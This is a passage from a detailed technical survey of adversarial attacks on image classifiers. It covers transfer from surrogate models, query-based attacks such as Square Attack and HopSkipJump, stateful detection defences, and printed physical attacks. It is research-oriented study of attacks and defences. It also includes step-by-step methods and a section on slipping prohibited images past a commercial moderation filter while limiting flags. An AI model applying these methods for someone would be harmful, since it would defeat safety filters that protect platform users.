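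A simplified calculation shows why averaging can help. Liu and colleagues found the gradients of different ImageNet networks to be roughly orthogonal, meaning at right angles, but even a small overlap is useful in so many dimensions. Suppose every network's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all networks and a private part, with the private parts at right angles to everything else. Let the cosine between any two gradients be c. If the attacker averages the gradients of k surrogates, the common part survives while the private parts partly cancel. The cosine between the average and the gradient of a new network is then

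c / √(c + (1 − c)/k).

With c = 0.05, this gives 0.05 for one surrogate, 0.09 for four and 0.15 for sixteen. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about ±0.003.

It also matters whether the attacker averages the surrogates' probabilities or their losses. Suppose one surrogate gives the target label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average probability is about 0.45, for a loss of 0.8, so success on the first surrogate partly hides the failure on the second. Averaging their separate losses gives 3.5, most of it from the second surrogate.

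An attacker with only one surrogate can get some of the benefit of using several by transforming the image. At each step, the attacker makes several copies, for example by resizing, shifting or rotating parts of the picture, and averages the gradients over them. A perturbation that depends on the surrogate's exact response to one arrangement of pixels will usually fail on some of the copies, so averaging favours perturbations that still work after small changes to the picture. These seem more likely to work on a different network.

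### The 2017 competition

In 2017 Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, that pitted independent teams' attacks against other teams' defences. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attackers submitted programs that had to perturb images without querying the defences. The final round used 5,000 secret images and capped the change to any pixel value (the l_infinity distance) at limits from 4/255 to 16/255 of the full range. Teams entered 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in that round.

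The best untargeted attack caused errors 78.2% of the time, averaged over the defences, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the best baseline attack. But against the most resistant defence, the winning attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time. The winning defence classified 95.3% of adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that was most effective against it. The defence with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, ranked 24th. An average over many attacks, including weak ones, was therefore a poor guide to how a defence would do against an attacker who chose an attack that worked well against it.

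The same team, from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks. Its members argued that the ordinary iterative attack "overfits" the surrogate, following slopes that exist only in that model. They added momentum, a running total of past gradients:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇_x J(x_t) / ‖∇_x J(x_t)‖_1, and x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}),

with the result kept within the allowed pixel range. The team set μ to 1. If one pixel's normalised gradient is 0.5, then 0.4, then −0.3, the ordinary attack raises the pixel twice and lowers it once. The running totals are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so the momentum attack raises it three times. For the untargeted track, the team applied this to a weighted average of the logits of eight networks.

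The best targeted attack scored 40.2%, and every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero. The 40.2% probably overstates transfer. The winners saw no transfer of targeted examples in their own tests, so they aimed at networks that defenders commonly used, and many of their successes may have been against defences built on those networks.

### When the attacker's guesses are wrong

Attackers seldom know how closely a surrogate resembles the target. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied whether the two models matched in dataset source, architecture and class balance. They collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 models with three architectures and four levels of class balance, and ran 12,960 tests.

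Transfer suffered most visibly when the surrogate and target had different architectures, where the researchers call the attacks "almost unsuccessful". The best attack overall, TI-FGSM, was the only one of the seven computed attacks designed for transfer. The study also included six edits that needed no model, such as blurring the picture or drawing a black square on it. These edits beat a computed attack in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed.

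This looks hard to reconcile with the 80% average that Liu and colleagues found between ImageNet networks. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so an untargeted attack has to achieve the same thing as a targeted one. An attack on an ImageNet model can succeed by changing "dog" to any of many other labels, while here the model must label the dog a cat. The attacks transferred poorly to the models that distinguished bicycles from motorbikes, which made few ordinary errors, and better to those that distinguished men from women, which made more.

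Class imbalance made one class easier to attack and the other harder. The most unequal training sets for the men-or-women models had 875 pictures of men and 3,500 of women. Attacks on pictures of men then worked regardless of the surrogate's balance, but it was very hard to make a model classify a woman as a man. A model trained on four times as many women as men is probably more likely to label an unclear picture as a woman, so an attacker needs less effort to make it misclassify a man.

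The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with the reverse, and concluded from the difference that the source matters. But the surrogate and target used different sources in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker's data comes from a different source than the defender's.

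### Transfer rates in 2026

Attacks have improved a great deal since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran many of them on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images with the same l_infinity limit of 16/255. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The targets included other convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The table shows untargeted success rates for six attacks. Its last column averages the seven undefended targets. Unlike the review's averages, it excludes ResNet-50 itself.

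| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Average of seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| DIM: momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
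| L2T: momentum, learned combinations of transformations | 99.5% | 95.1% | 63.2% | 85.5% |
| OPS: random transformations and random perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

The first two rows fit the Tsinghua team's account of overfitting. Ten steps fool the surrogate twice as often as one step does but fool the other models less often. The later rows show how much an attacker gains by averaging over altered images, even with the same surrogate. Many recent attacks need more computation because they compute gradients for many copies of each picture, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation they use.

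Adding surrogate models also helps. Using momentum against four convolutional networks together raised success on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%, and on Swin, another transformer, from 28.1% to 65.3%. The same kind of averaging did almost nothing for targeted attacks on transformers, where the basic ensemble attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 0.0% of images for ViT and 0.9% for Swin.

Some targeted attacks do transfer well. L2T, which was developed for untargeted attacks, produced the chosen label 77.6% of the time, averaged over the same seven undefended models. The review's text ranks Everywhere first among attacks that transform images, but its table shows a higher average for L2T on those models, where Everywhere averages 54.0%. OPS led the untargeted test but reached only 23.7% in the targeted one, so a good untargeted result doesn't guarantee a good targeted result.

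Most of the simpler untargeted attacks succeed about 40% of the time against the benchmark's model trained on adversarial examples, almost regardless of how well they transfer to other models. This rate counts any wrong label, so much of it may come from images that the model would misclassify without an attack. Targeted attacks seldom have this problem because an ordinary error rarely produces the chosen label. Every targeted attack scored 0.3% or less against this model except OPS, which scored 45.2%. That is more than twice its rate of 19.7% on undefended VGG-16, which is odd enough that somebody should check the result before relying on it.

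Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones their inventors could have compared them with. Some researchers had tested attacks on unrounded pixel values, although a real attacker usually has to save the picture as an image file, which rounds those values. Published claims of record transfer rates therefore deserve some caution.

### From open encoders to closed models that describe images

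An attacker can use the same approach on a closed vision-language model, one whose developer does not release the parameters. Zini and colleagues' attack needs gradients only from a vision encoder, so the attacker can run it on one or more open encoders and submit the resulting image to the closed model.

Such images may transfer because of how developers train image encoders. They often do this contrastively, training an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Wang and colleagues say the resulting shared embedding space helps attacks transfer between vision-language models. If two encoders have learned from similar captions, a change that moves the embedding of a tank image towards "ambulance" in one may do the same in the other.

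How well this works depends on which image encoder the closed model uses. If its developer has reused a public encoder without changing it, the attacker effectively has white-box access to that part. If the encoder is different, the attacker faces the usual difficulties of transfer and also needs the language model to name the intended object. Zini and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded at most 46% of the time even when it used each model's own encoder, so it should do worse with a different one. Averaging over encoders and image transformations might recover some of the loss. Attacks such as VLAttack change the picture and the text together, so their results don't show how well the picture alone would transfer.

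### Do models make the same mistakes because they learn the same features?

According to the linear account, adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar weights, so one perturbation lines up with all of them. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were nearly orthogonal, which counts against this explanation for those networks, although they also found that the boundaries between classes lined up well. Papernot and colleagues found correlated gradients, but between a target model and a substitute they had trained to imitate it.

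Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). On their account, images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. They call these non-robust features, because a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network learns to use them. A second network trained on similar images tends to find the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them will mislead both.

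Their best-known experiment tested this with a deliberately mislabelled training set. They took ordinary training images, chose a random target label for each, and perturbed the image until a standard network gave it that label. They then replaced the true label with the target, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" once the network classified it as a cat, even though it still looked like a dog.

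The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels. It did far better than chance. Since they had picked the labels at random, the visible dog could not have helped the network predict "cat". The useful information must have come from the perturbations, and real pictures of cats must contain it too, or it would not have helped on the test.

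This result is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that generalise to real images. It also bears directly on transfer, since the second network learned from perturbations computed against the first. The second network could use these patterns even if, as a sceptic could argue, the perturbations passed on some of what the first network had learned from correct labels. The experiment doesn't show that every successful perturbation contains such patterns, and the low transfer rate of iterative FGSM suggests that many rely on quirks of one model.

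If the useful patterns are in the images, networks with very different designs should learn some of the same ones. Results from the 2026 benchmark fit this prediction. ViT, a transformer, gave the attacker's chosen label for 41.5% of the images that L2T had computed on a convolutional network, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 labels. The low success rates of earlier attacks on transformers were therefore partly a failure of the attacks. Fenaux and colleagues found in 2025 that transfer works better when the surrogate and target both have a defence or both lack one, which also fits the theory if defended models rely on different features. But the theory doesn't predict how much transfer to expect between two given models, or why averaging four surrogates helps untargeted attacks so much more than targeted ones.

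### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to that class. In most of their tests, the threshold is a probability above 0.9. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start with random noise and adjust it along the gradient until the network is that confident it shows a cat. For an ordinary network, the resulting image still looks like noise.

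They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ_1 to λ_D of the samples along D independent directions:

d = (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²).

d is 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is along one direction. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, natural pictures of one class have a participation ratio of about 10, while the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class have a ratio of about 3,060. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do, which gives the hypothesis its name.

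Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set filling so much of the image space must pass close to almost any picture, including pictures of other classes. They found support for this in 18 networks. The networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, which were further from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In the few classes with the lowest dimensions, some samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

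The correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability, since training on adversarial examples could lower the dimension and raise the robust accuracy separately. Dimension alone also doesn't determine distance. Each half of a square is two-dimensional, but a point in the right half can be far from the left half. In the researchers' simplified model, where each set is an ellipsoid, raising the dimension to its maximum reduces the average squared distance from about 500 to about 50. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows a squared l_2 distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The model therefore gives the right trend, but its average distance is still too large for an attacker to cover. The distances measured for the least robust networks are much smaller and approach zero.

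The hypothesis has a larger gap as an explanation of transfer. It predicts that each vulnerable network will have adversarial examples near almost every picture, but not that two networks will have them in the same places. The comparison of 18 networks didn't test this, because it measured each network separately. Two networks could both confidently classify vast numbers of noise images as cats and still classify a particular perturbed dog differently.

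Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting non-robust features means giving up on making machine vision resemble human vision. This objection concerns what researchers should aim for and doesn't affect the relabelling result. Their fairer criticism is that such features alone wouldn't explain why robust networks have lower-dimensional sets overall. The two accounts are compatible, since a network could learn real but fragile patterns from its training images and also respond confidently to many images unlike any it has seen. The feature account has better evidence as an explanation of transfer. Researchers could test the geometric account directly by measuring how much two networks' sets for the same class overlap near real pictures, and whether that overlap predicts the transfer rate between them.

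## What can an attacker learn by sending images and reading the answers?

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on a surrogate, because every answer gives some information about the target itself. How much depends on the kind of answer. If the service returns a score for every class, the attacker can see whether a small change has made the correct label less likely, even when the top label stays the same. The attacker can't see this if the service returns only the top label. Researchers call attacks that use scores "score-based" or "soft-label", and attacks that use only the label "decision-based" or "hard-label".

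### Measuring the gradient through scores

Anyone who can read scores can measure the slopes that make up the gradient by comparing nearby points. *ZOO* (2017) estimates the slope for pixel value i as

g_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h,

where f is a loss computed from the returned scores, e_i changes only value i, and h is a small number. For an image with 150,528 values, one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an iterative attack such as PGD needs a new gradient at every step. *ZOO* avoids this cost by picking one value or a small batch at random, estimating only those slopes, and updating those values before moving on.

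A cheaper method changes all the values at once in random directions. The attacker draws n random patterns u_1 to u_n, tries each in both senses, and averages the results:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ_j [(f(x + h·u_j) − f(x − h·u_j)) / 2h] · u_j.

With 50 patterns, this takes 100 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues estimated gradients with natural evolution strategies in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), and reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

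The estimate is very inaccurate. With 50 patterns, the attacker can measure only the part of the gradient that lies along them. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/d), where n is the number of patterns and d is the number of pixel values. For 50 patterns and 150,528 values, the cosine is about 0.018, which is an angle of about 89 degrees. If the slopes stay constant, a step along the estimate changes the loss about 1.8% as much as a step of the same l_2 length along the true gradient.

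This is still about seven times better than a single random direction, and the errors partly cancel as the attacker adds more patterns. After 10,000 queries, a common limit in experiments, the cosine is about 0.18, so a perturbation in that direction has to be about five and a half times as long as the ideal one to have the same effect. The permitted change is often large enough for this. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed an average l_infinity change of only 0.004 to make Inception-v3 mislabel an image, while many query experiments allow 0.05.

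### Random search

An attacker can also try changes without using the gradient and keep the ones that help. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that draws one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and either adds it to the image or subtracts it. The attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made random search much more efficient by choosing changes that suit image networks. Their l_infinity version works as follows:

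1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full limit ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the model and compute the true label's score minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the new square if this margin has fallen, and discard it otherwise.
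5. Stop when the margin is negative, which means that the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

For a 224 by 224 image and 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels across to about 3. Squares work well because convolutional filters are also square, so a square patch contains more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50, it took an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. On VGG-16, the median attack needed one query, so the striped starting pattern alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

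Random search sometimes beats white-box attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with perturbations of l_2 norm up to 2.0, although Mądry and colleagues had trained it against l_infinity perturbations. PGD with 100 restarts left the network with 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack, a random search, left it with 16.7%. This is another hardness inversion, since a white-box attacker could have run Square Attack too. PGD did worse because it follows the network's gradients, which were a poor guide to adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking.

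### Walking along the boundary

Without scores, most queries near a correctly classified picture are uninformative because they return the same label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that the label typically changes only at the decision boundary, the surface between two classes, so the attacker has to search close to it.

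Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which works on large networks using only the predicted label. It starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original picture, however little the two look alike. This can be random noise for an untargeted attack, and is a real picture of the target class for a targeted one. The attacker takes a small random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then checks the label. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again. The attacker discards any step that restores the correct label. The image gradually comes to resemble the original while the model still misclassifies it.

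The attacker also uses the results of the sideways steps to check their length. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, and the attacker shortens them.

On ResNet-50, the attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge. An attacker who only wants a passable image can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started with a picture of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

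The Boundary Attack wastes queries because it learns nothing from a rejected step except that it failed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those failures to estimate a direction. Each round of their attack has three stages:

1. Search between the current misclassified image and the original by repeated halving, until the image lies almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Add B small random perturbations u_1 to u_B to this image, one at a time, and record φ_b = 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average of φ_b·u_b approximates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
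3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result. Then return to stage 1, which brings the image closer to the original.

In stage 2 the attacker learns only which side of the boundary each test image is on. This reduces accuracy only modestly. If the boundary is flat and the image lies exactly on it, 100 labels give a direction with a typical cosine of about 0.021 to the true one, compared with about 0.026 from 100 changes in score. Most of the disadvantage of using labels comes from having to find the boundary again in each round and start from a distant image.

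On 100 ImageNet pictures, HopSkipJump reached a median l_2 distance of 2.30 from the original after 5,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 31.95. Targeted attacks were much slower. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was 10.95 when it had to produce a randomly chosen label, compared with 0.84 when any wrong label counted.

### How many queries does an attack take?

The table gives results for undefended ImageNet models. The Square Attack rows come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, the last row from Chen and colleagues, and the others from Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. The label-only results are the number of queries needed to bring the median distance down to the limit, at which point the attack has succeeded on about half of the images.

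| Attack | Answer | Model | Perturbation limit | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | Inception-v3 | l_infinity 0.05 | 99.7% | Mean 197, median 24 |
| Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-50 | l_infinity 0.05 | 100.0% | Mean 73, median 11 |
| Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-50 | l_2 5 | 99.3% | Mean 616, median 170 |
| RayS | Label | ResNet-50 | l_infinity 0.031 (8/255) | About 50% | 328 |
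| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | l_infinity 0.031 (8/255) | About 50% | 3,591 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | l_2 10 | About 50% | 1,752 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | ResNet-50 | l_2 10 | About 50% | 4,555 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | Label | ResNet-50 | l_infinity 0.091 (23/255) | About 50% | 20,000 |

RayS resembles Square Attack but uses only the model's predicted label. It describes a direction as a pattern of plus and minus signs, flips the signs in one rectangular block, and uses a single query to check whether the new pattern fools the model at the current distance. The attacker uses more queries to measure the new, shorter distance to the boundary only if the pattern passes this check.

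These figures don't measure the effect of scores alone, because the limits and success rates also differ. Square Attack's averages also leave out failed attacks, which used all 10,000 queries. Still, an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs tens to hundreds of queries if the classifier returns scores, and hundreds to thousands if it returns only labels.

Targeted attacks can take far more queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* includes a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some classes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one published image from this attack took about 20,000 queries, with a perturbation limit of 25.5/255. It also cites a 93.6% success rate for the same researchers' targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a limit of a million queries.

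According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), label-only attacks still need many very similar queries, "often up to tens of thousands". For targeted attacks, *GuidedRay* (2026) gives the attacker one or more correctly classified pictures of the target class to start from. These are usually easy to find because ordinary photographs will do. *GuidedRay* and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) both set a maximum number of queries in advance, and the latter counts an attack as failed if it finds no valid image within that budget. Success rates are therefore comparable only at the same query budget and perturbation limit.

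Query counts measured in the laboratory can also be too low for a real service. The formula in *HopSkipJumpAttack* gives test perturbations a length of about 0.00007 around an image at l_2 distance 10 from the original, while one 8-bit step is about 0.004. An attacker who has to upload ordinary image files can't submit differences that small. Debenedetti and colleagues found that many label-only attacks need substantial changes before they work on valid 8-bit images.

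### When some queries cost more than others

A query count treats every query as equally expensive. That is reasonable for a paid labelling service with a fixed fee per image, but not for a filter that punishes people for what they upload. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a social media filter can upload holiday photographs all day, but a few uploads that the filter flags as prohibited may cost them the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate an attack's cost as

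cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c_0 is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the filter flags. By this measure, existing attacks do badly. At least half of the queries in every label-only attack they tested returned the label the attacker was trying to escape. For RayS, it was 244 of 328.

Part of the problem is the search by repeated halving. With 1,000 possible positions for the boundary, this search takes about 10 queries, and about half of them are flagged. An attacker can instead start on the unflagged side and move towards the original image one position at a time. This may take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. As a compromise, the attacker can take large steps until the first flag and then small steps within the last interval, which takes at most about 63 queries and raises at most two flags.

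The researchers tested their stealthier version of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reduce the median perturbation to 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The stealthier version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If flags carry no penalty, ordinary RayS is better for the attacker because it needs 28% fewer queries. The stealthier version is better once a flag is about as bad for the attacker as having to make another query. Its advantage grows with the penalty, since it draws less than half as many flags.

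The detector was a paid service that did not penalise anyone for sending such images, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated a real platform's penalty from Meta's published rules as of 2023, which restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under those rules, the ordinary attack would use up 25 accounts per image and the stealthier one 12. The exact numbers are guesswork because platforms reveal little about their filters, but the comparison between the two attacks doesn't depend on how many violations a platform allows.

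Avoiding flags can also require far more queries. The stealthiest l_2 attack, a modified HopSkipJump, reduced flagged queries on ImageNet by a factor of 1.56 but multiplied unflagged ones by about 1,419. Based on the counts for ordinary HopSkipJump, an attacker would make about 1.1 million extra queries to avoid roughly 340 flags. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that such attacks may not be worthwhile against real systems.

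A filter can catch a transfer attack, though such attacks have been described as perfectly stealthy. The attacker designs the image without querying the target, but the filter can flag the finished image, and the attacker then has to try another. Training a substitute model on the target's answers also triggers flags, because the attacker has to submit prohibited images as well as permitted ones to get labelled examples of both.

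### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Query attacks send the classifier hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, a pattern that a defender can recognise. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for this pattern. Such a "stateful" defence can detect an attack while the attacker is still searching for an adversarial example, unlike a defence that examines each image by itself.

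*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts of a stateful defense. A feature extractor turns each image into a compact description, a store holds the descriptions of earlier queries, and a threshold sets how similar two queries must be to raise an alarm. After an alarm, the service can reject the query or ban the account.

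The 2019 detector compared image descriptions computed by a neural network. *Blacklight* (2020) argues that this detector was slow and cleared its history after each detection, so it caught only a small share of an attack's queries and a patient attacker could continue from several accounts. Blacklight instead compares short digital fingerprints, which is much faster. It computes them from rounded pixel values, so near-copies of an image still share some fingerprints.

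Blacklight also keeps one query history for all users. If each account had its own history, an attacker could split 1,000 similar queries among 100 accounts and leave only ten in each. A shared history removes the benefit of splitting them, as *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) explains, but Blacklight must then compare every query with other users' images. In early tests, Blacklight reduced the success rate of some leading query attacks to as little as 0%.

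Those attacks had made no effort to avoid detection. Attackers who know about the defence have done much better, as the title of the 2023 paper indicates. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already designed attacks to evade their own kind of defence when they proposed it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later attackers who tune the direction and size of their changes so that no two queries are similar enough to raise an alarm. This usually makes their estimates less accurate, because test images further from the boundary provide less information about its local slope. A defence that fails to stop such an attacker may therefore still make the attack less efficient.

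A stricter threshold would catch more of these queries but also raise more false alarms, because people upload several shots of the same scene and successive frames from a fixed camera are almost identical. *Query Provenance Analysis* identifies such false alarms as a basic weakness of comparing queries in pairs, and instead looks for patterns across a series of queries.

### Rate limits, hidden scores and account costs

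A rate limit determines how long an attack takes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take about 11 hours, neither of which would stop a determined attacker. Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day, as of 2023, is far more restrictive. An attack with 328 queries would fit into one day, but one with 20,000 would take more than eight days from a single account.

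Hiding scores forces an attacker to send more queries but doesn't prevent the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that security-critical systems return confidence scores. If they're right, the most efficient results in the table apply mainly to services that sell image labelling. The cost of accounts probably deters attackers more than hidden scores do, especially when a system locks users out after a few flagged attempts, because attackers can't avoid that cost by working faster.

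None of these measures corrects the model's errors, and they do little against an attacker with good surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models to attack Google Cloud Vision, changing each pixel value by at most 12/255. The attack changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Rate limits and query histories are of little use against so few queries. If the attacker can reuse the finished image, as a spammer can, even an attack that uses up 25 accounts may cost little per message over thousands of messages.

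## Do the attacks work through a camera and in commercial products?

A car or an entrance camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker can only change something in front of the lens, and the change must still fool the classifier after being printed and photographed.

Distance, angle and light can each weaken a perturbation. Suppose one pixel of a printed picture is 8 steps (out of 255) too bright and the pixel beside it is 8 steps too dark. From twice as far away, both may fall on a single camera pixel, which records roughly their average, so the perturbation disappears. A block of twenty pixels that all shift the same way would survive. Tilting the picture moves each change to a different place on the classifier's pixel grid, where the gradient may have the opposite sign. Dim light that halves every pixel value also halves the perturbation.

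Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe three more obstacles. A digital attack can alter the whole picture, but someone who tampers with a road sign can't alter the background. A camera may not register very faint changes. Printers can produce only some colours, and reproduce those inexactly.

### Printed photographs and spectacle frames

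In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested how many ordinary perturbations still fool a classifier after being photographed, without adapting them to the camera. They computed adversarial examples against Inception-v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the photographs. Each row of the table comes from 102 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, excluding a few photographs in which the software couldn't find the codes.

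| Attack and limit | Clean photos classified correctly | Adversarial files classified correctly | Adversarial photos classified correctly | Perturbations destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16/255 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, 16/255 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely label, 16/255 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
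| Least likely label, 4/255 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

The network classified some pictures correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The last column gives the share of these that the network classified correctly again after the researchers printed and photographed the attacked versions.

The iterative attack aimed at the label the network considered least likely was the strongest on digital files but the weakest after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. This is supported by a further test using only pictures that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence as files. Printing and photography then destroyed more of the iterative perturbations (60.0% instead of 40.4% for the basic version) but fewer of the FGSM ones. In separate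 digital tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of iterative perturbations, while changes in brightness and contrast undid far fewer.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the 2016 experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro. This time, printing destroyed plain FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the network classified the photographs correctly. When the attack computed its loss from predictions on the physical images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Different printers, cameras and pictures could explain why the FGSM results differ, so the 2016 survival rates probably shouldn't be applied to other equipment.

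Mahmood Sharif and colleagues adapted their attack to the physical world in 2016 by printing colour patterns on spectacle frames to fool a 39-layer face-recognition network. According to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), the attacker collects several portraits and searches for one pattern that works on all of them. Such a pattern is less likely to depend on the exact pose in one photograph. Sharif and colleagues also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) shows Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, wearing frames that made the network identify him as the actress Milla Jovovich.

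The frames could change only a small part of the picture, but they could change that part a lot. They were made for one wearer and for portraits taken from the front. Eykholt and colleagues point out that pose, distance and lighting varied little. These conditions are a reasonable model of a person standing at an entrance gate, but not of someone walking past a street camera.

### Optimising over random transformations

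Athalye and colleagues proposed a general method, called expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one image, the attacker chooses a range of conditions T, such as the angles and lighting that a camera might encounter, and solves

maximise E_{t∼T}[log P(c | t(x′))] − λ · E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original, x′ is the attacker's version, c is the target label, and t is a random transformation drawn from T. E is the average over these draws. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label across the transformations, the second penalises visible differences d, and λ sets the balance between them. At each step, the attacker averages the gradients over a random batch of transformations, much as transfer attacks do over altered copies of a picture.

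Near-total failure in one case counts heavily, as it does when an attacker averages the losses of several surrogates. A perturbation that gives the target label a probability of 0.60 from both the front and the side therefore scores better under this method than one that gives it 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from the side.

The attacker must be able to compute gradients through each transformation, which is easy for rotation or a change in brightness. For a solid object, Athalye and colleagues used simple 3D graphics software that, in a given pose, calculates each pixel as a weighted sum of the colours on the object's surface, plus a constant. The attacker can therefore trace the gradient from the picture back to the surface colours.

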